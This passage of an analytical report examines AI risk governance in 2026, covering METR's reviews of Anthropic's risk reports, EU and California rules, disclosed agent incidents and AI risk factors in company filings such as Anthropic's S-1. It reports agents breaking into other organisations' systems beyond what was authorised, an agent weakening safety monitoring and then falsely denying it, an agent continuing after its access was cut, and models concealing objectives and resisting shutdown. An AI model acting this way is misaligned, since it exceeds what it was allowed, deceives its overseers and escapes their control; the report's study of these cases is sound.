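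This is much less reassuring than a plain "low". If the models are safe mainly because they cannot yet do great harm, they become less safe as their capabilities improve. Anthropic's policy allows for this kind of argument, under which the case "may initially be relatively simple" and rely heavily on capability limits. As models improve, the company expects to need other evidence, including evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage. METR's criticism suggests that this evidence was not yet strong enough to replace capability limits as the main argument.

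Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR reached similar verdicts on automated research. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the rating. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". By November, METR was less comfortable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

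Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement. METR had extensive access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but readers have to take them largely on trust, and outside review was supposed to solve that problem.

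Access has improved in other respects. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the team's reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such comparisons would help to show whether "low" means the same thing at different companies.

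### What the law adds

Developers wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats loss of control as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter must assess all four risks, decide in advance what level of each they would accept, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Signing is optional, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU AI Act.

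Signatories must therefore include loss of control on their list of risks, a question that ordinary companies can avoid by never raising it. But the code lets developers propose their own thresholds, so a company can comply with the code even if regulators or researchers consider its threshold too high. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

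California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must address catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lists a model evading the control of its developer or user as one cause of such risks.

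California's law sets no capability threshold and does not require a developer to stop at one. It mainly makes a company's own promises enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. For a developer with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $900 million, so the European rules give it a much stronger financial reason to comply. Enforcing promises can also encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic addresses California's definition of "catastrophic risk" in a separate compliance document and uses the term in its ordinary sense in its own policy.

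SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare portal breach would probably not have qualified, since nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. The law is designed for events much closer to a catastrophe than most incidents companies have disclosed so far.

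### What the models did in practice

In 2026, developers disclosed several incidents in which their agents took actions nobody had authorised. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a separate evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that some of these actions affected real people and organisations. The testers had switched off the security safeguards that come with Anthropic's released models, so the rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower.

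One of the four cases is relevant to the risk reports because it involved an early version of Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic rated in February 2026 as posing a very low risk of sabotage. The incident took place in January, but Anthropic's first search of its records missed it, and the company discovered it only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The missed case shows that a finding of "no evidence" depends on how well the company has looked. The February rating may still have been right, because breaking into one system is far from a global catastrophe.

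Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two alignment problems in addition to the security problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Both are misalignment as this report uses the word, though neither implies that the models wanted to escape human control.

Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by the 16th, most of them from May or June. On 20 October, OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News, OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI's 2025 framework had listed undermining safeguards among the risks that needed more research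 before the company could set a threshold.

Few of these incidents would trigger a threshold in any of the frameworks. Thresholds mostly describe what a model can do and how catastrophic the result could be, so a developer can follow its framework and still have an agent break into a stranger's computer. The incidents still appear to have changed the companies' behaviour. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both afterwards reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, to improve safety.

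Both companies deserve credit for publishing. Much of what outsiders know about these failures comes from the developers, and a company that disclosed nothing would look safer. A long list of incidents may therefore reflect a more thorough search as well as worse models.

On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Act would not cover some of the work in which developers are most likely to first encounter a dangerous model.

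### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

In November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on more than two dozen sources, who described models that had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

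OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The latter point is consistent with its list of pathways, most of which begin inside an AI developer.

The two dozen sources are not a representative sample, and "many" could mean a small fraction of the staff at companies of this size. Worried people may also be more willing to talk to a journalist. But the sources have seen models that outside researchers have not, and their concern is consistent with METR's view that limited capabilities were the main reason to consider the July models safe. The newer models are more capable, so this is probably a weaker reason to consider them safe.

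If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed publicly, its policy requires it to publish an analysis of those risks within 30 days. The 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes that determination, so employees who are alarmed by a model first have to persuade their managers. Employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, and at least one board member must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct.

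## Telling investors: AI risks in company filings

Companies usually keep their risk registers private, but a company listed on an American stock exchange must tell investors about its most important risks every year in a report called Form 10-K. A company about to sell shares to the public for the first time does so in an offering document called Form S-1. Both contain a section of risk factors, which describes what could harm the business or its investors. Thousands of companies publish these sections in a standard format, so researchers can count how many mention AI and see which concerns they raise.

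### What the law requires

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to discuss the material factors that make their shares a risky investment, and to explain how each one affects the company or its shares. It discourages listing risks that could apply to any company. Companies that list them anyway must put them at the end of the risk factor section, under a separate heading. If the section is longer than 15 pages, it needs a summary. Smaller companies can leave risk factors out of their annual reports.

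The US Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In 1988 it added that, for events that may never happen, materiality depends on both the event's probability and its size relative to the company as a whole. This test gives unlikely disasters more weight than a risk matrix does. A 1% chance of bankruptcy could easily be material, although the retailer's matrix would rank it below a data leak.

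However, the test covers only the event's effect on the company's investors. Suppose the retailer is listed. When its purchasing agent kept placing orders after an engineer had cut off the agent's access, the company lost $9,000, or less than 0.002% of its $500 million value. Its lawyers could safely leave the incident out of its filings, because the test does not depend on whether anyone was able to stop the agent.

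The test also gives an odd result for the worst outcomes. A catastrophe that destroyed the whole economy would ruin shareholders of both an AI developer and a supermarket, so it gives an investor no reason to prefer one share to the other. A lawsuit that would hurt only the developer would be a reason to prefer the supermarket, so an investor who cares only about picking the better share could reasonably pay more attention to the lawsuit.

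### Why risk factors are long and vague

Lists of risk factors tend to grow because shareholders may sue if a company leaves out a risk that then happens, whereas including one that never happens only adds a paragraph to the filing. Listing a risk is therefore not the same as predicting it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* makes this point about SpaceX's filing, and adds that risk factors protect companies from later liability as well as warning investors.

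The pressure is greatest when a company first sells shares to the public. It is then liable to buyers for a material error or omission in the offering document, even an innocent one. The legal protection that Congress gave to companies' forecasts also does not cover initial public offerings (IPOs).

Specific admissions are more dangerous than general ones because an opponent can quote them in court, so lawyers have good reason to mention many risks and describe each loosely. They also read other companies' filings. Omitting a risk that every competitor lists looks careless, and wording that has caused no trouble elsewhere seems safe to borrow.

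The retailer's lawyers might write, "AI tools that we use may not perform as intended, which could harm our reputation and results." That would cover a chatbot's wrong answer, the deletion of 4,000 customer records and an agent that carried on after someone tried to stop it. An investor could not tell which of these had happened, if any.

This vagueness has a limit, because describing something as a mere possibility can mislead investors if it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a case against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet had told them that its risk factors had not materially changed, although managers allegedly knew that a software bug had exposed users' data. Companies are now careful to avoid this problem. SpaceX, for example, begins its risk factors by stating that any past events it mentions are only examples, and that readers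 should not infer from them whether other risks have already occurred.

### How many companies mention AI risks

The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 of the largest listed US companies. The Conference Board's *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* reports that the share of these companies disclosing at least one AI risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 58% in 2024 and 72% by August 2025.

The group's April 2026 press release gave a higher figure, 83%. This probably includes another round of annual reports, since most large companies publish theirs in February or March. Companies that reported between August and December 2025 are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because about 55 of them would have had to mention an AI risk for the first time. If the newer figure does cover another year, the yearly increase has slowed from 46 points to 14 and then 11, which is unsurprising because few companies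 are left that don't already mention an AI risk.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, at Maastricht University, studied a much wider group of more than 7,000 companies. They searched annual reports for 2020 to 2024 for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". They checked 385 of the matches by hand and found only two that had nothing to do with AI. The share of companies mentioning AI among their risk factors rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, with most of the increase after 2022.

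The Maastricht figure for 2024 and the Conference Board's for 2025 probably cover many of the same documents, because companies file their report for one year early in the next. If so, the gap between 43% and 72% is mostly due to company size, because the Maastricht group includes small companies that do not have to list risk factors.

Neither increase shows that AI became dangerous to ten times as many companies in four years. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, lawyers had an obvious reason to add a paragraph about AI risks and plenty of examples to copy. The SEC also warned companies against "AI-washing", or exaggerating their use of AI. This may help explain why, in the Maastricht results, 26% of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business, while only 7% did the reverse. The 26% includes the car parts retailer AutoZone and the department store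 chain Kohl's.

### Which AI risks they describe

To find out what companies were worried about, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues closely read the AI risk statements of 50 companies. They chose 20 at random, another 20 at random from companies that had just begun to mention AI and mentioned it only as a risk, and the ten largest US technology companies. Two researchers independently sorted 444 sentences into four overlapping groups: legal, competitive, reputational and societal.

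Legal risks came up most often, with an average of 11 mentions per filing. They include new regulations, the cost of compliance and lawsuits over intellectual property. Competitive risks, such as falling behind rivals or having to invest heavily to keep up, averaged eight mentions. Societal risks averaged five and reputational risks two.

These averages cannot be simple sentence counts, although the published table describes them that way, because 444 sentences across 50 companies is only about nine each. They may count labels, since one sentence could receive several. Because it is unclear what was counted, the order of the averages is more trustworthy than their values.

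For the societal risks, the researchers used the categories of the MIT risk repository described at the start of this report. An appendix gives the number of companies that mentioned each category. The table adds together the three groups' counts for the most common categories and for those related to loss of control.

| Risk category | Companies out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 27 |
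| Lack of capability or robustness | 19 |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 15 |
| Leaks of private information | 14 |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human values | 0 |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 0 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 0 |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |

The typical entry in the first category is about hackers. The energy technology company Baker Hughes, for instance, expected attackers to use AI to become more sophisticated.

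Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that no company disclosed dangerous capabilities as a risk. They do not comment on misalignment in the text, but the appendix shows that none of the 50 companies disclosed it either. The general random group had only 20 companies, so a result of zero is consistent with a true share as high as about 15%. Five companies also described AI failures too generally to fit a specific category, and one of them might have had misalignment in mind.

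The zero among the ten technology companies is more striking because it doesn't require generalising from a sample. The ten include Microsoft, whose 2025 safety framework covered advanced autonomy, and Alphabet, whose Google DeepMind published a 2025 framework covering reasoning that could undermine human control. Yet neither company's annual report for 2024, filed before April 2025, contained anything that the Maastricht researchers classified as AI pursuing its own goals. The companies' safety staff wrote the frameworks about what a model might do to the world, while their securities lawyers wrote the reports' risk factors about what might happen to the share price.

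The large technology companies also tended to attribute harm to others. Meta warned that it might lack insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties that use its AI technologies, which is a legitimate concern for a company that lets others download its models. But these companies usually used general or hypothetical terms to describe problems that their own engineering could cause, such as bias or inaccuracy. Companies outside the technology sector mentioned technical limitations more often, perhaps because they were describing products made by other companies.

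Some companies were more specific. The consultancy Cognizant said that testing new AI applications for safety, accuracy and bias can be costly and complex, and could reduce its profit margins. Even here, the concern for investors is the cost of testing rather than what might happen without it.

### Why reputation ranks so high

Reputation was the most common AI concern in the Conference Board's study, cited by 38% of S&P 500 companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20%. But reputation ranked seventh in the survey reported in Stanford HAI's AI Index, where 37% of respondents considered it relevant.

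The two percentages are nearly the same. Reputation leads in filings because the other risks score much lower there than in the survey. Cybersecurity, for example, drops from 72% to 20%. A survey respondent can quickly tick a sixth or seventh risk, but a company's lawyers have to approve each disclosure. Most companies also had a risk factor on hacking long before they used AI, and annual reports now contain a separate section on cybersecurity. A company may not see a need to mention AI there.

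The format of risk factors also encourages companies to cite reputation. Companies have to explain how each risk affects them, and they can plausibly cite reputational damage for nearly all of them. If a chatbot insults customers or an agent deletes their records, the company can write that customers might lose trust in it. The survey listed reputation as an alternative to inaccuracy or privacy, but a lawyer writing a filing can add it to either risk.

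This may also explain why reputation ranks first in one study of filings and last in the other. The Conference Board counted companies, while the Maastricht averages reflect how much each company wrote. If many companies mention reputation only briefly but write at length about regulation, both results would be correct.

So the high rank for reputation is weak evidence that executives consider it their biggest AI problem. It mostly shows that companies expect other problems to hurt them financially by damaging their reputation.

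### Anthropic's offering document

In its S-1, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic tells prospective shareholders that advanced AI could endanger humanity. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes in its risk factors.

The section is also long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, and Mills gives a length of 69,800 words. Meta's offering document had 15,600 words on risk. But length is a poor measure of danger. Quantinuum makes quantum computers, which are not expected to escape human control, and its risk section had 50,400 words.

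Most of Anthropic's risks are commercial. It could lose key staff or one of its few very large customers, or fail to get enough computing power. It has committed about $750 billion to computing, according to Mills, but its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. An investor valuing the shares would probably spend more time on that mismatch than on the risk of human extinction.

Still, Anthropic is far more explicit about loss of control than any of the 50 companies in the Maastricht sample. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its AI could "behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Mills reports that Anthropic also admits that models are getting better at circumventing oversight, and that agents may soon do more work than human reviewers can monitor. It further acknowledges that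 AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and have attempted to resist being shut down.

Some of the warnings concern Anthropic's use of its own models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a passage saying that Claude models write a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. Misaligned behaviour in this work could undermine the research or lead to "models operating outside of our intended controls". Anthropic adds that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". This is close to METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports, but it appears in a document for which Anthropic is legally liable.

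Anthropic also describes past incidents, including the break-ins by its models during security tests. In one case, according to Mills, a model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at somebody's private data. Anthropic told investors it had seen no sign that the models were pursuing aims of their own or trying to avoid monitoring.

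ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Given the Alphabet case, the most informative words are "have been", because they disclose that the safeguards have already been circumvented.

### How harm to the public becomes harm to the business

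Three sentences from the filing show how Anthropic turns a danger to the public into a risk for investors.

1. Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns about advanced AI. Without proper safeguards, it could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or give it a high degree of autonomy. The potential victims are everyone, and shareholders do not come into it.

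2. Anthropic then explains how AI systems could cause harm by themselves. Through misalignment, badly specified objectives or self-preserving behaviour, they might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". This describes active loss of control fairly well, except that Anthropic does not discuss whether people could regain control. It also no longer mentions who would be hurt.

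3. Finally, Anthropic considers what would happen "even if our own models do not cause such harm". A serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the industry's reputation, provoke a public backlash and lead to "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business". The loss is now Anthropic's, and it results from how other people react to the harm.

The same pattern appears elsewhere in the filing, as the table shows.

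| Danger | Consequence that Anthropic gives for itself |
|---|---|
| Models improve too quickly for adequate safety measures | Safety incidents, regulatory intervention or reputational harm |
| AI speeds up research beyond Anthropic's ability to evaluate new models | Damage to the business |
| Criminals or governments misuse the models, or safeguards fail | Harm to the company |
| An AI catastrophe causes enormous losses | The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover them |

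The SEC's rules require this format, so it doesn't show that Anthropic cares about harm to humanity only because it could lead to lawsuits. But the format affects what a reader learns. The third sentence lists strict regulation as a harm, although the public might need it after such an incident. The filing also treats public anger as a harm, whether or not it is justified.

Investors can also lose money if Anthropic is too careful. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer on AI, reports that the company's core plan is for AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. So automated research is a risk to shareholders if it moves too fast to be safe or too slowly to compete. Investors can't compare these two risks using the filing, because risk factors do not normally include probabilities. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief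 executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Under the Supreme Court's test, a probability anywhere near that range would clearly be material.

Mills calls the document unusually candid, while Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger quite a lot, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and "only in the passive voice", and Anthropic mostly treats alignment as a routine problem. Both views are reasonable. No comparable company has told investors so much about loss of control, but Anthropic reports that some people have raised concerns, which is weaker than saying it shares them. The weaker wording also suits a company that has to satisfy both investors and safety researchers with the same statement.

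### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026 and filed to go public a few months later. Its risk factors take up 38 pages, according to Ortutay. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 1 June, lists the possible failure of its Starship rocket first.

SpaceX writes mostly about content and regulators when it discusses AI. It warns that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could lead to reputational harm, explicit or exploitative images, misinformation and legal claims. It discloses that authorities in several countries are investigating allegations that people used its AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, or images of children in sexualised contexts. Satter, Wang and Dastin point out that SpaceX lists "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past" as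 one consequence.

These harms are serious and have victims, and investigations have already started. They fit the materiality test much better than loss of control does, because investors can see which regulators, lawsuits and markets are involved.

AI agents get less attention. SpaceX mentions "errors, and other issues related to AI agents" in a list of cybersecurity problems, next to hallucinations and hidden instructions from attackers. Another long list includes "AI deception", between sycophancy and consumer protection, but SpaceX does not make clear whether this means AI deceiving people by itself or helping somebody else do so. The phrase "loss of control" appears in a passage about spacecraft that might break up over populated land. xAI's safety framework of August 2025 had treated loss of control of AI as one of its main categories of risk.

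The contrast with Anthropic partly reflects the two businesses. SpaceX also has to cover risks from its rockets, satellites and social network, so AI is only one of its subjects. Anthropic sells only AI and presents itself as the careful developer, so warnings about AI support its sales message and protect it in court. With that reputation, it would also look evasive if it left out the risk of extinction. The difference in page counts therefore does not show that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than Grok.

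OpenAI's lawyers were also preparing a public offering by September 2026, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). The article parodies an AI company's risk factors, and the first entry offers "no guarantee" that the company's products will not bring about the collapse of civilisation. Anthropic's actual filing, seven weeks later, was fairly similar to the parody.

A filing by OpenAI would be a better comparison than SpaceX's, because OpenAI competes more directly with Anthropic and has had similar incidents. When its agent broke into the Medicare portal in June 2026, OpenAI was private and had no public shareholders to inform. If it had been listed, it would have had to decide whether the breach was material. Its lawyers could have argued that it wasn't, because there was no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. That argument would have been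 harder to make after the Australian prime minister raised the breach at the United Nations.

### Investors' losses and everyone else's

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers the harm AI could do to Anthropic's shareholders but not the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, maintains a register of 103 AI risks with the charity Oxfam. The register records who was harmed, including people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic content. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills.

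Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", and argues that the company's legal form supports this. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance shareholders' interests with those of the people its conduct affects, and to report periodically on how it has served those people. The statement would have to explain, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

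Some of the criticism is misdirected. A prospectus is meant to inform people who might buy shares, and one covering every social effect of AI would be even longer and probably less useful to them. Several of the register's examples also have little to do with Anthropic, which did not build the Dutch algorithm. The company already publishes risk reports that cover harm to the public, although they concentrate on catastrophes and would not help a worker who is losing skills.

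The stronger part of the argument is that the law gives investors a right to one kind of information and gives other people much less. A shareholder who loses money because of a misleading risk factor can sue Anthropic under securities law. A member of the public who relied on the risk reports would find it much harder to sue. Companies therefore have the most reason to be accurate in the document that covers public harm only where it affects the business.

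Better disclosure rules might help. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend that the SEC issue more specific rules for AI, particularly for companies central to developing it. They note that companies often under-reported cybersecurity and climate risks until regulators stepped in. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity, companies wrote more about it, but researchers disagree about whether the quality of their disclosures improved.

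Companies would find it harder to rely on borrowed wording if they had to report facts. If listed companies had to state how many times in the past year an AI agent had kept operating after someone tried to stop it, the retailer would have to answer "once". Few investors would care about the $9,000, but researchers could combine the answer with thousands of others.
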